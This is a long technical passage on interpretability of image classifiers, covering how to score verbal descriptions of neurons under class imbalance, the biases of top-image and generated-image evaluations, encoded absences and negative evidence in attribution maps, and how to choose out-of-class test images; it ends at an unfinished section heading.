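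The table compares this case with a class that is a hundred times as common. In both cases, the rule misses 10 percent of the accepted images and wrongly fits 0.91 percent of the rejected ones.

| | 50 accepted images | 5,000 accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted images that fit the rule | 45 | 4,500 |
| Rejected images that fit the rule | 455 | 410 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.09 | 0.92 |
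| F1 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| IoU | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.945 | 0.945 |

Accuracy is the share of all images on which the rule and the network agree. For the rare class it is 99.1 percent, although the rule is wrong about ten of every eleven images that fit it. Accuracy is high because it counts the 49,495 images that the network rejects and the rule excludes. A rule that fits no images would score even higher, at 99.9 percent.

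Balanced accuracy averages the rule's success on accepted images (0.90) and on rejected images (0.991), so the empty rule would get only 0.5. But the 455 false alarms barely lower it, because they are only about 0.9% of the rejected images. Doctors face the same problem when they screen for a rare disease. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on early oesophageal cancer, warns that a detector with good balanced accuracy can still produce a prohibitive number of false alarms.

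F1 exposes the broad rule, but it falls as the class becomes rarer. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) derives this fall and favours AUC, which doesn't depend on rarity. AUC is the probability that a random accepted image fits the description better than a random rejected one. For a yes-or-no rule it equals balanced accuracy, so it would be 0.945 in both columns. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that context determines whether a measure should depend on rarity. A developer who wants to know which images the network will accept needs precision, which F1 includes, and should therefore compare F1 values only between rules for the same class.

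### Spoiling a correct description on purpose

Oikarinen and colleagues used these observations to design two tests of the measures. Both tests start with a correct description and a list of the images that fit it.

- In the missing-labels test, they strike each fitting image off the list with a probability of one half. The description is now too narrow.
- In the extra-labels test, they add random images until the list is about twice as long. The description is now too broad.

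A sound measure should give the spoiled list a lower score than the original in both tests. Oikarinen and his co-authors rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001.

If a rule matches exactly the 50 accepted images out of 50,000, narrowing it to exclude 25 of them lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67 and accuracy from 1 to 0.9995. Broadening it to include 50 more images also lowers F1 to 0.67, and accuracy to 0.999. Halving or doubling the number of matched images in this way lowers F1 by a third however rare the class is, but accuracy changes less for rarer classes.

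They tested 18 measures on vision and language models in eight settings, and on simulated units that were active on anywhere from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. To pass, a measure had to detect the damage in more than 90 percent of cases throughout. The table shows the averages for the real units.

| Measure | Missing labels noticed | Extra labels noticed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | pass |
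| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | pass |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | pass |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | fail |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | fail |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | fail |

Correlation is the Pearson correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the concept. AUPRC averages precision over different levels of recall. Only the first five measures passed. Two others were borderline, and the remaining eleven failed, mostly because they handle rare concepts badly. On simulated units that were active on at least a tenth of the inputs, nearly every measure except recall detected the extra labels.

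The researchers repeated the tests on an ImageNet network with real broader and narrower categories, because random additions may seem a poor imitation of a description such as "animal". The same five measures still detected more than 90 percent of the spoiled descriptions.

F1 and IoU passed less convincingly than the averages suggest. In one of the eight settings, the output units of a network that recognises scenes, they detected missing labels only 57 percent of the time. Perhaps so few images passed the threshold that how many of them lost their labels was a matter of chance. In two other settings, the units were inside the network and nobody knew their correct descriptions, so the researchers used the category with the highest IoU, which biases the test in IoU's favour. Correlation needs no threshold and detected at least 97 percent of the spoiled descriptions in all eight settings.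 Adding the same constant to all of a unit's activations makes no difference to the network, but it ruined the results of cosine similarity.

Passing is a minimum requirement, so the researchers also compared the measures more directly. They used the output units of an ImageNet transformer, whose correct descriptions are the class names. They scored every pairing of a unit and a name, and checked whether the correct pairings ranked highest. A result of 1 means that every correct pairing scored higher than every wrong one. With the 1,000 ordinary classes, recall scored 0.999. When they added 400 units and names for broader categories, recall fell to 0.08, while F1 fell only to 0.88 and correlation to 0.94. Recall therefore looks excellent on a benchmark where no candidate description is broader than another, but verbal explanations of a real network aren't guaranteed to meet that condition.

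### Judging a description by the top images

Despite this, researchers usually check a description of a unit by showing people the images that activate it most and asking whether the description fits them. This measures only recall. In the example with 50,000 photographs, the raters would see some of the 50 accepted ones and agree that nine in ten fit the rule. They would never see the 455 photographs that fit the rule but are rejected by the network.

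Many descriptions also come from top images. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the existing approach as giving a model the images with the highest activations and asking it for an explanation. This can produce descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. Suppose a unit responds strongly to black cats and moderately to all other cats. Its top images are all black cats, so "black cat" fits every one of them. A rater who sees only those images will approve the description, and its recall will look poor only if the threshold for accepting an image is low enough to include the other cats.

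The opposite error occurs in explanations of language models. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examines a unit that an existing tool had described as "web development instructions". Texts written to fit that description did not activate the unit, because it responded to one programming language, Dart. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight units whose descriptions scored above 0.9 in an automated test but which never responded to newly written texts of the same kind. For three of the eight, the way the new texts began may explain the lack of response.

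### Why a few random images don't help much

One possible remedy is to mix the top images with random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this with 25 images from the top 0.2 percent and 25 random ones. Using correlation, they detected extra labels on almost every unit with all the images, but on only 60 percent of units with this sample.

The random half is too small to catch the errors. In the 50,000-photograph example, a random photograph has a 0.91 percent chance of being one of the 455 false alarms. A sample of 25 contains none of them about four times in five, and the broad rule then looks perfect on the rejected side.

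Huang and colleagues found that descriptions of neurons can score well and still be too narrow or too broad. GPT-4 had described neurons of an older language model, GPT-2 XL, and each description had been scored on five top examples and five random ones. They took 300 descriptions with scores of at least 0.8, had another language model write texts that fit each one, and searched a large body of text for other things that activated the neuron. The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50. Among these descriptions, a higher original score did not go with a higher F1 (correlation −0.1), though correlations tend to be weak when the scores cover a range as narrow as 0.8 to 1.

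An evaluator can oversample the informative images as long as the calculation corrects for it. Suppose the evaluator checks all 50 accepted photographs, of which 45 fit the rule, and a random 1,000 of the 49,950 rejected ones, of which about nine will fit. Dividing 45 by 45 + 9 gives a precision of 0.83, which is far too high. Each photograph sampled from the rejected group represents about 50 rejected photographs, so the nine represent about 450, and the corrected precision is 45/495, or 0.09.

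*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) applies this principle in a human study. The researchers first used SigLIP, an image-text model that takes little compute to run, to guess which images contained the concept. They then showed people mainly the images that would affect the correlation most, and weighted the answers to correct for this selection. This method needed about one-thirtieth as many images as random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

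Human error also makes rare concepts difficult to handle. The online raters in this study were wrong about 13 percent of the time. If such raters judged all 50,000 photographs for a rule that fits only 500, they would wrongly mark more than 6,400 of the others as fitting. The researchers therefore combined the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was to be present in each image.

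They compared five ways of describing units, using 100 units from each of two ImageNet networks. The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of 0.19, and the others had between 0.12 and 0.16. Two of the researchers had developed Linear Explanations earlier, and it relies on SigLIP, which they also used to help choose the images and supply the prior. It still came first in both networks when they used a uniform prior, but its lead was smaller. The researchers attribute its success to fitting the whole range of activations, whereas the other methods focus on the highest ones. All five correlations are low, which may be due to poor descriptions, noisy ratings or units that no short phrase can describe.

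Randomly chosen rejected images are also mostly easy cases. A rule about cows will seldom fit a photograph of a teapot, so horses, sheep and empty meadows are more informative tests. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which concerns language models, tests each description on random inactive examples and separately on harder ones, where a similar unit is active. Keeping the two results separate is sensible because a sample full of hard cases doesn't reflect how often the rule goes wrong on ordinary inputs.

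### Generated images and narrow descriptions

An image generator can also produce images that fit a description. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) compares a unit's activations on such generated images with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. Its main measure is the probability that a generated image activates the unit more than a control photograph does. For output units, the correct class names scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, and random names scored a little below 0.5.

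This test can reveal that a description is too broad, which looking at top images does not. If a unit responds only to dogs, many of the pictures drawn for "animal" will leave it inactive. But the test has the opposite bias, because it barely lowers the score of a description that is too narrow. Every picture drawn for "dog" activates the pets unit, and so does every picture drawn for "pet". If one control photograph in a hundred shows a pet, both descriptions will score about 0.99. The cats that "dog" fails to cover are among the controls, but there are too few of them to change the score much.

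Oikarinen and colleagues trace the bias to incomplete labels. The evaluator treats only the generated pictures as examples of the concept, even though some control photographs also show it. A measure sensitive to missing labels would give a correct description a lower score, so evaluators choose measures that are insensitive to them. These measures also can't detect when a description covers only part of what the unit responds to.

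The generator may add to the bias, because a broad description can get a low score when the generator produces poor images of it. Kopf and her co-authors found that one method, MILAN, scored little better than chance, and they attribute this partly to abstract descriptions such as "white areas", which are hard to depict.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) still uses this approach. It has a language model propose descriptions, generates five pictures for each, and keeps the description whose pictures activate the unit most on average. To avoid descriptions that are too specific, its last step proposes a more general one. But the general description is kept only if its pictures produce a higher average activation than those of the specific ones, which is unlikely for a unit that responds most strongly to one narrow type of image.

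They also report how well each description predicts activations on natural images, using SigLIP to estimate how well each image fits.

| Network and training data | Method | Score on generated images | Correlation on natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | LINE | 0.97 | 0.081 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Describe-and-Dissect | 0.85 | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | LINE | 0.94 | 0.036 |
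| ResNet-50, Places365 | Describe-and-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.057 |

Scores near 1 on generated images accompany correlations near 0 on natural ones, and the two measures rank the methods in opposite orders on Places365 scene photographs. The low correlations show that success on generated images poorly predicts how a unit behaves on real photographs. They don't prove that the descriptions are too narrow, since SigLIP's estimates are imperfect and every method had low correlations.

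The two tests are biased in opposite directions, so an evaluator can use one to compensate for the other. Oikarinen and his co-authors suggest estimating precision from generated images and recall from people's judgements of real ones, then combining the two into an F1 score.

### A rule that fits every image

A rule with perfect recall and precision can still describe the wrong feature. Suppose that every image a network classifies as "cow" shows a cow on grass, and that no rejected image contains either. "Contains a cow" and "contains grass" both have an F1 of 1, and thousands more photographs of the same kind would not distinguish between them. The evaluator needs images that contain only one of the two, such as a cow on a beach or an empty meadow, or an intervention that changes one without changing the other.

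More detailed rules have the same limitation. If "grass" is too broad, a developer might add an exception for pictures with a fence, thinking that a fence lowers the cow score. The new rule may fit every image in the collection either because the network responds to fences or because the fenced fields happen to contain horses.

What activates a unit inside a network may also differ from what the unit does. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes this distinction for language models, where a unit may predict the sentiment of a text without contributing to the model's own judgement of sentiment. Huang and colleagues tested for such contributions by transplanting activations from one input to another. On most tasks, neurons selected using GPT-4's descriptions affected the model's answers about as much as randomly chosen neurons did.

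## Evidence against a class: features whose absence counts

A developer who suspects that a fence lowers the cow score can't check this on photographs of cows in open fields. The attribution maps of those photographs may all be correct, but none will mark a fence, because the photographs don't contain one. A description of the class based on these maps would include what raises the cow score but omit what lowers it, so it would wrongly include the cows behind fences that the network rejects.

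### Encoded absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study features of this kind. Let $z$ be the activation of a unit, which can be a class logit, and let $C$ be 1 if the image $x$ contains a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't. The unit encodes the absence of the feature, in the context of $x$, if

$$z(x, C = 1) < z(x, C = 0)$$

Under this definition, adding the feature to an otherwise unchanged image must lower the activation. It isn't enough that the feature and high activations rarely occur together. But a drop of any size, even on a single image, satisfies the definition.

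A network can encode the absence of a feature with a negative weight on that feature and a source of positive activation. Suppose one unit detects the shape of a cow ($h$), another detects a fence ($f$), and a unit in the next layer computes $z = 2h - 3f$, followed by a ReLU.

| Image | $h$ | $f$ | $z$ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in an open field | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cow behind a fence | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
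| Fence without a cow | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Empty field | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here the cow supplies the positive activation. Without a cow, the output is zero whether or not there is a fence, so the fence does not affect later layers. A constant could also supply the activation. For example, a unit that computes $2 - 3f$ is active on every image without a fence.

For the cow in the open field, $f$ is zero, so a method that multiplies weights by activations gives the fence detector a contribution of −3 × 0 = 0. A gradient map usually misses the fence too. If the fence detector is a ReLU unit, it is off for this photograph and passes no gradient back to the pixels. Both maps are correct for this photograph, but they don't show that the network counts a fence as evidence against the cow class.

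### Maps and patches from other classes

To find such features, Hesse and colleagues compute a class's attribution map on an image of a different class, which they call a non-target attribution. For example, the cow map of an image of a horse behind a fence should give the fence negative values if the fence lowers the cow logit. The attribution method has to preserve signs, so a gradient map that uses absolute values won't work. Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, instead compare the maps of several classes on the same image.

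Their other technique is feature synthesis by minimisation, which looks for the image with the lowest activation:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x z(x)$$

The search uses the activation before the ReLU because the ReLU sets all negative values to zero. In their ImageNet experiments, the researchers searched real photographs for the patches with the lowest activation instead of synthesising patches. They acknowledge that other researchers had already minimised activations and computed gradients for classes an image doesn't belong to. Their main contribution is interpreting the results as evidence of encoded absences.

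A negative region in a non-target map suggests, but does not prove, that a feature counts against that class. Covering 1,000 classes on 50,000 photographs would take 50 million maps, so Hesse and colleagues computed maps only for the ten photographs containing the least-activating patches for each unit in a late layer of a ResNet-50. The average negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 for ten random photographs. Some of the negative attribution in the random photographs may come from suppressing features, but attribution maps are also noisy. To tell the difference, a developer has to remove the region and check whether the class's logit rises.

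### A green pixel

Hesse and colleagues first tested their techniques on a two-layer network, small enough to inspect, that had learned to distinguish two classes of generated images. Each of the 20,000 images had 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red, blue and purple on a black background. Half of the images also contained one green pixel and formed class 1. The rest had no green pixel and formed class 2.

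The average logit for class 2 was positive for images without a green pixel and negative for images with one. But on images from class 2, integrated gradients marked only the red and blue pixels, which supply the positive activation. The patches with the highest activation also showed only those colours. A developer would conclude that class 2 means "contains red or blue pixels", which is true of every image in both classes.

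The new techniques corrected this. On an image from class 1, the map for class 2 gave the green pixel a negative value, and the least-activating patch contained a green pixel. The weights confirmed both results. The maps also showed that red pixels lowered the logit for class 1, although the number of red pixels is unrelated to the class.

There is a complication, because the weights of the two outputs were roughly mirror images. As a simplified version, let $g$ be the response to green and $r$ the response to the other colours, with logits

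$$y_1 = g - r, \qquad y_2 = r - g$$

Adding $g - r$ to both logits gives $y_1 = 2(g - r)$ and $y_2 = 0$. The difference between the logits stays the same, so all the labels and probabilities do too. But the logit for class 2 is now constant and no longer depends on green pixels. The claim "the logit for class 2 encodes the absence of green" is therefore true of the original network and false of the altered one, although the two classify all images identically.

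Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove a general version of this for HiResCAM, an attribution method whose values for a class add up to its logit. Adding the same arbitrary map to every class's map changes neither the probabilities nor the difference between any two classes' maps. That difference therefore describes the decision in a way that a single map doesn't. An absence encoded in a single logit is part of how the network computes its answer, but it may not affect which images the network accepts.

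### Units in ImageNet networks

Hesse and colleagues then looked for encoded absences in three ImageNet networks. For each unit in the last layer before the classification layers, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner. The table shows the mean activation over all units.

| Network | Unaltered | Random patch | Most-activating patch | Least-activating patch |
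|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, the least-activating patches lowered the mean by 2.04 and random patches lowered it by 0.30. In the ResNet-50, the drops were 0.15 and 0.02. Random patches also have sharp edges and make the picture look unnatural, so edges and unnaturalness can't account for most of the drop that the least-activating patches caused in the two convolutional networks.

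The effect in the transformer was much weaker, 0.10 compared with 0.04 for random patches. The researchers also used a different measure, the lowest value among the transformer's tokens, each of which corresponds to a small square of the image. Pasting in a patch chosen for its low activation tends to lower that minimum even if the rest of the image is unaffected. Even the most-activating patches lowered it slightly.

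The choice of patches favours a large effect in the convolutional networks as well. The researchers slid a window across the ImageNet validation photographs in steps of 16 pixels and kept the eight patches with the lowest activation for each unit. For photographs of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, that is eight patches out of about seven million. This method can show that suppressing patterns exist, but not how often they matter in ordinary photographs. Patches that strongly suppress some other unit would have been a stricter control than random ones, because they would be just as extreme.

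The measure adds to the problem because the activation is averaged over all positions in the image, so a patch with very low values lowers it even if the response to the rest of the photograph is unchanged. The average also includes negative values, and with patches of 64 by 64 pixels, the VGG19 mean fell to −0.38. A ReLU later sets negative totals to zero, so part of the measured drop does not affect the class scores.

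Hesse and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between least-activating and random patches for all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in the ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the transformer. They conclude that most units encode absences. This is true by their definition, but it is also expected, because trained units usually have some negative weights and any pattern that acts through one of them can meet the definition. The size of the effect is therefore more informative than the number of units.

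They also tested an earlier method by Mu and Andreas, which describes units with logical phrases that can include "not". Patches showing the excluded concepts lowered the VGG19 mean only slightly, to 2.51 from 2.53 with random patches for the same units. The method adds a "not" when a concept and the unit's activity don't overlap in a collection of images, but that lack of overlap doesn't show that the concept suppresses the unit.

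To see how the ResNet-50 uses absent features, the researchers inspected units that matter for particular classes. In their examples, the least-activating patches often came from related classes, such as the Leonberger for a unit that helps recognise border collies. This may help the model tell similar breeds apart. However, the researchers illustrated only three units, and for each they picked three of the eight patches by hand to make the pattern clearer, while the full sets were more mixed.

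### From units to labels

A unit's activation can fall without changing the label, so Hesse and colleagues tested whether the label changed too. For every validation photograph that the ResNet-50 had classified correctly, they found the unit that contributed most to the label and pasted that unit's eight least-activating patches along the photograph's border. The label changed in 84 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for random patches.

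Most of this difference may have a cause other than absence. A patch that shows part of a Leonberger can lower the activation of units that support "border collie" and also raise the activation of units that support "Leonberger". The researchers separated the two effects by capping every unit at its original activation. The label then changed in 8.2 percent of cases, compared with 3.5 percent for random patches, which reduced the gap from 76 percentage points to less than 5.

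The remaining gap is direct evidence that suppression affects some of this network's decisions. It may underestimate the effect, since the patches targeted only one unit per photograph. It may also overestimate the effect in practice, because few photographs contain eight of the most suppressive patches in the whole collection. The experiment doesn't show how often the network correctly rejects an ordinary photograph because of a suppressing feature.

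### A skin-lesion classifier

Encoded absences matter for debugging if they allow a bug to survive a repair. In a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, colourful patches (real stickers in this case) often appear next to benign lesions. Hesse and colleagues imitated this by adding an artificial one to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones. They then trained classifiers with a penalty on the attribution that falls on the patch:

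$$L = \mathrm{BCE} + \lambda\left(\frac{|A(x, t)\,P(x)|}{|P(x)|} + \frac{|A(x, t')\,P(x)|}{|P(x)|}\right)$$

BCE is the ordinary training loss, $P(x)$ marks the pixels of the colourful patch, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $A(x, t)$ is the integrated-gradients map for the true class, and $A(x, t')$, the non-target attribution, is the map for the other class. "Presence debiasing" uses only the map for the true class, with double weight. Since only benign training images have patches, this penalty discourages the network from using a patch as evidence for "benign" but not as evidence against "malignant". The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

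| Validation images | No debiasing | Presence only | Presence and absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches on benign lesions, as in training | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| No patches | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Patches on malignant lesions only | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The non-target term raised accuracy from 0.41 to 0.59 when the bias was inverted, but it roughly doubled the computation needed for training. The accuracy gain was similar when only half of the training images carried the bias (0.46 to 0.64), but much smaller for a transformer (0.56 to 0.60).

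After both kinds of debiasing, a patch still pushed Hesse and colleagues' network strongly towards "benign". The network recognised 88 percent of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43 percent with one. For benign lesions, accuracy was 74 percent without a patch and 91 percent with one. The results on inverted images don't fit well with the researchers' description of the network as "largely debiased", or with their conclusion that the strategy "successfully removes the bias". They drew that conclusion because a network trained without patches also reaches 0.81 on images without patches.

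Tests on images without patches can't show how a network responds to patches. In the experiment with the weaker bias, the network trained without any debiasing scored 0.82 on images without patches but 0.41 on the inverted ones. The comparison on patch-free images also favors the method, because the researchers chose $\lambda$ to give the best accuracy on unbiased data.

The researchers don't report how the network trained without patches performs on malignant lesions with patches. A patch might make any network less likely to answer "malignant", for instance by covering useful skin, in which case part of the 45-point drop would not be left over from the training bias. Without this control, the experiment shows reduced dependence on the patch but doesn't establish that the dependence was removed.

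A developer looking at the attribution maps would have missed the model's remaining dependence on the patch. The patch's share of the attribution was supposed to measure this dependence, but training with both penalties reduced that share on the inverted images to 0.08, from 0.47 without debiasing. Adding the patch still changed the model's answer for nearly half of the malignant lesions.

It is also debatable whether the network had learned two biases. With two classes, the label depends only on which logit is higher. If only the benign logit is penalised, the network can shift its use of the patch to the malignant logit and still make the same decisions. Setpal and Liu point out that this weakens any training penalty based on single-class maps, and they penalise the differences between maps instead. On their account, presence debiasing failed because it constrained only one of the two logits.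 That explains, without a separate kind of bias, why the non-target term helped, but it doesn't explain the bias that remained after both logits had been penalised.

### What would have to be added

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, had already argued that an explanation should include what is missing. They borrow the term "pertinent negative" from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever might have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. For an image classifier, a pertinent negative is a small addition that would change the label. For example, the network would label one handwritten 3 as a 5 if the digit had a short horizontal line at the top.

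To find a pertinent negative, they search for an addition $\delta$ that makes the following quantity small:

$$\max\left\{s_t(x + \delta) - \max_{i \ne t} s_i(x + \delta),\; -\kappa\right\}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score for class $i$, $t$ is the original label, and $\kappa$ is the margin by which another class's score should exceed the score for $t$. The search also penalises large additions and, optionally, images that look unlike the training data. The search can only add ink, whereas an ordinary counterfactual search can also erase it.

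A pertinent negative also differs from a negative region in an attribution map. A negative region is a part of the image that counts against the label, such as a stray mark that makes a 3 look slightly like an 8. The line at the top would count against "3" if it were there, so its absence supports the label. Dhurandhar and colleagues think that someone who asks why the network answered "3" mainly wants the supporting evidence.

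They report that adding the pertinent negatives changed the label in every case. This shows only that the search worked, because the search looks for additions that change the label. A changed label also doesn't show that the classifier encodes the absence of a feature, because the line at the top may lower the logit for 3, raise the logit for 5, or do both.

The method also needs a pixel value that represents "nothing". In a picture of a digit, that value is black. For colour photographs, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest using the most common pixel value as the background, but Hesse and colleagues object that black areas in a photograph can be meaningful. Adding a fence to a photograph also hides part of the field behind it, so adding can't be strictly separated from erasing. Dhurandhar and colleagues expect pertinent negatives to be most useful when classes are similar. A list of the missing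 features that kept a network from labelling an aeroplane "microwave" would be long and unhelpful.

### Explaining "no tumour"

Some classes consist of absence. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, consider a network that labels brain scans "tumour" or "no tumour", and they ask what would explain the second answer. They apply a general definition of causal explanation with two main conditions. A set of pixels, with the values they have in this scan, explains "no tumour" if

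- imposing those values on other scans gives "no tumour" with probability at least $\beta$ (sufficiency), and
- among scans that have those values and that label, the probability is at least $\alpha$ that some minimal change involving one of these pixels would turn the label into "tumour" (necessity).

The set must also contain no superfluous pixels.

Rare findings cause trouble here, as they did for verbal rules. If the network detects a tumour in one scan out of 1,000, fixing the value of almost any single pixel still gives "no tumour" about 999 times in 1,000. If that pixel could also be part of a tumour, it meets both conditions well, but nobody would accept one dark pixel as the reason for a clean result. Chockler and Halpern therefore recommend calculating the probabilities over patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be very close to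 1. The explanation then has to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites.

This also shows why an ordinary heat map is a poor explanation of "no tumour". Explanation tools typically rank pixels by importance and highlight the top ones, but a tumour could be anywhere in the brain, so no region stands out. Chockler and Halpern suggest citing a net of healthy pixels spaced more closely than the width of the smallest tumour, so that no tumour could fit between them.

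The net is a good reason to believe that the patient has no tumour, but it may not explain the network's answer, because the network may not have learned that tumours have a minimum size. If a speck between the pixels of the net can make the network answer "tumour", the net is not sufficient. A developer could test this by keeping the net fixed and varying the other pixels. Chockler and Halpern offer definitions and arguments but no experiments, and they warn that computing such explanations may be difficult.

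### Why this class and not another

Class-contrasting explanations compare the evidence for competing classes. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), subtract the maps of the other classes from the map of the class in question:

$$\phi^t_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s \ne t} \alpha_s \phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{y_s}}{\sum_{k \ne t} e^{y_k}}$$

Here $\phi^s$ is the map for the logit $y_s$ of class $s$, and rival classes with higher logits get more weight. If the horse logit is 1 and the sheep logit is 0, we subtract 0.73 times the horse map and 0.27 times the sheep map from the cow map. For gradient maps, the result is proportional to the gradient of the softmax probability, so a developer can compute it in one step by taking the gradient of the probability instead of the logit.

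In one example, a network labelled a black-footed albatross as a northern fulmar, with probabilities of 0.73 for fulmar and 0.22 for albatross. The Grad-CAM maps for both classes highlighted the bird. Blurring the regions that the ordinary map marked as counting against "albatross" made that label less likely, whereas blurring those marked by the contrastive map raised its probability to 0.84.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the main experiments on bird photographs for which the network gave its second choice a probability above 0.1. On average, the second choice had 29 percent of the top two classes' combined probability. When they kept only the regions that supported the second choice and blurred the rest, its share rose to 46 percent with ordinary Grad-CAM and 76 percent with the contrastive version. They could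 not reproduce the look of the original heat maps, but they confirmed that following the ordinary gradient mainly changes the logit, while following the contrastive one changes the probability and the accuracy, so each map is more faithful to the quantity it explains.

A whole-output explanation covers all the leading classes together. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) groups classes that often appear together among a network's top answers, contrasts the groups with one another, and then contrasts the classes within each group. For a photograph of a cello and a guitar, the network's top five classes were cello, violin and three guitar-like instruments. The maps first separated the two objects, then showed that the bottom of the cello's body supported "cello" over "violin", while the middle of its strings supported "violin".

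Sixty postgraduates from a machine learning course tried to match two maps with two easily confused labels. They succeeded 83 percent of the time with the two-stage maps and 45 percent with separate maps for each class, which is about chance. The separate maps were evidently too similar to tell apart. But the higher figure partly measures plausibility, since people would match a map highlighting a red cross with "ambulance" rather than "police van" whether or not the network used the cross.

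All of these contrastive maps describe only what is in the photograph. They also mix regions that lower the class's own logit with regions that raise a rival's. *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* (2019) separates the two kinds by searching twice for regions that would raise the class's probability if blurred. One search focuses on the class's own logit and the other on its rivals' logits. In a picture of a mobile home, the windows lowered the "mobile home" logit, while parts of a truck raised the logits of other classes. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-19, both searches achieved about 49 percent of the possible improvement.

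### "Lacks X", "contains Y" and "another class won"

A network may reject the class "cow" for a photograph because it detects too little evidence for a cow, evidence against a cow, or stronger evidence for another class. The table extends the earlier toy example, in which a cow in full view has logits of 2 for cow, 1 for horse and 0 for sheep.

| Reason for the rejection | Cow | Horse | Sheep | Test | Expected result |
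|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks X: the cow's head and body are out of view | −1 | 1 | 0 | Bring them into view | Cow logit rises to 2 |
| Contains Y: a saddle lowers the cow logit | −1 | 1 | 0 | Remove the saddle | Cow logit rises to 2 |
| Another class won: a saddle raises the horse logit | 2 | 4 | 0 | Remove the saddle | Horse logit falls to 1, cow logit stays at 2 |

An image that lacks X and an image that contains Y can get exactly the same scores, so a developer has to alter the image to tell which feature is responsible. The repair depends on the cause. If the error comes from the missing head and body, the network may need training pictures of partly visible cows. If it comes from the saddle, the network needs pictures of cows with saddles, and more pictures of partly visible cows would help little.

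The saddle can stop the classifier from labeling the cow "cow" either by lowering the cow logit or by raising the horse logit. Comparing the cow logit with that of a third class, "sheep", helps to distinguish the two. If the saddle lowers the cow logit, that logit falls relative to both the horse and sheep logits. If the saddle raises the horse logit, the cow logit falls relative only to the horse logit. These comparisons, like the label, depend only on differences between logits. The skin-lesion classifier has no third class to compare with, so for its labels, "malignant because there is no patch" and "benign because there is a patch" are the same rule.

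An encoded absence can also appear as a missing feature or a present one, depending on the photograph. If a fence lowers the cow logit, the network accepts one cow partly because its field has no fence and rejects another because there is a fence in front of it. The rejected photograph is easier to learn from because the developer can point to the fence, remove it and score the picture again. With the accepted photograph, the developer would first have to think of adding a fence.

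## Designing an experiment on out-of-class images

A developer who has thought of a feature that might matter, such as the fence, still has to choose images to test it on. For the class "cow", out-of-class images include a horse on a beach, an empty meadow, a horse with grass pasted around its hooves and a plate of noodles. These images test different claims about the network, so the developer should choose a claim before collecting images.

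### Four kinds of test image

Suppose the explanation is that a network recognises cows by grass.

| Test images | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary out-of-class photographs | Other animals, some of them on grass | Does the network reject images that it should accept according to the explanation? |
| Photographs of the feature without the class | Empty meadows | Is the feature enough for the label "cow"? |
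| Images of other classes with the feature inserted | A horse on sand, with grass pasted in | Does adding the feature to an image change its cow score? |
| Images of no class the network knows | An animal missing from the list of classes, on grass or on sand | Does the explanation predict which wrong label the network gives? |

Ordinary photographs test whether the explanation holds as a rule, much as precision does. Suppose the developer randomly selects 1,000 photographs of animals other than cows, and 200 of them contain grass. If the network labels 6 of the 200 "cow", the rule "the network accepts any image with grass" is wrong about the other 194. Grass may still matter, though. If the network labels only 2 of the 800 photographs without grass "cow", its error rate is twelve times as high with grass (3 percent) as without it (0.25 percent). But sheep look more like cows than most animals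 do, and they usually stand on grass, so the sheep could explain the difference.

If the developer samples ordinary photographs at random from the images the classifier will receive in use, the share it wrongly accepts is an estimate of its error rate there. The other designs use images selected or made specifically for the test, so their error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

### Photographs of the feature without the class

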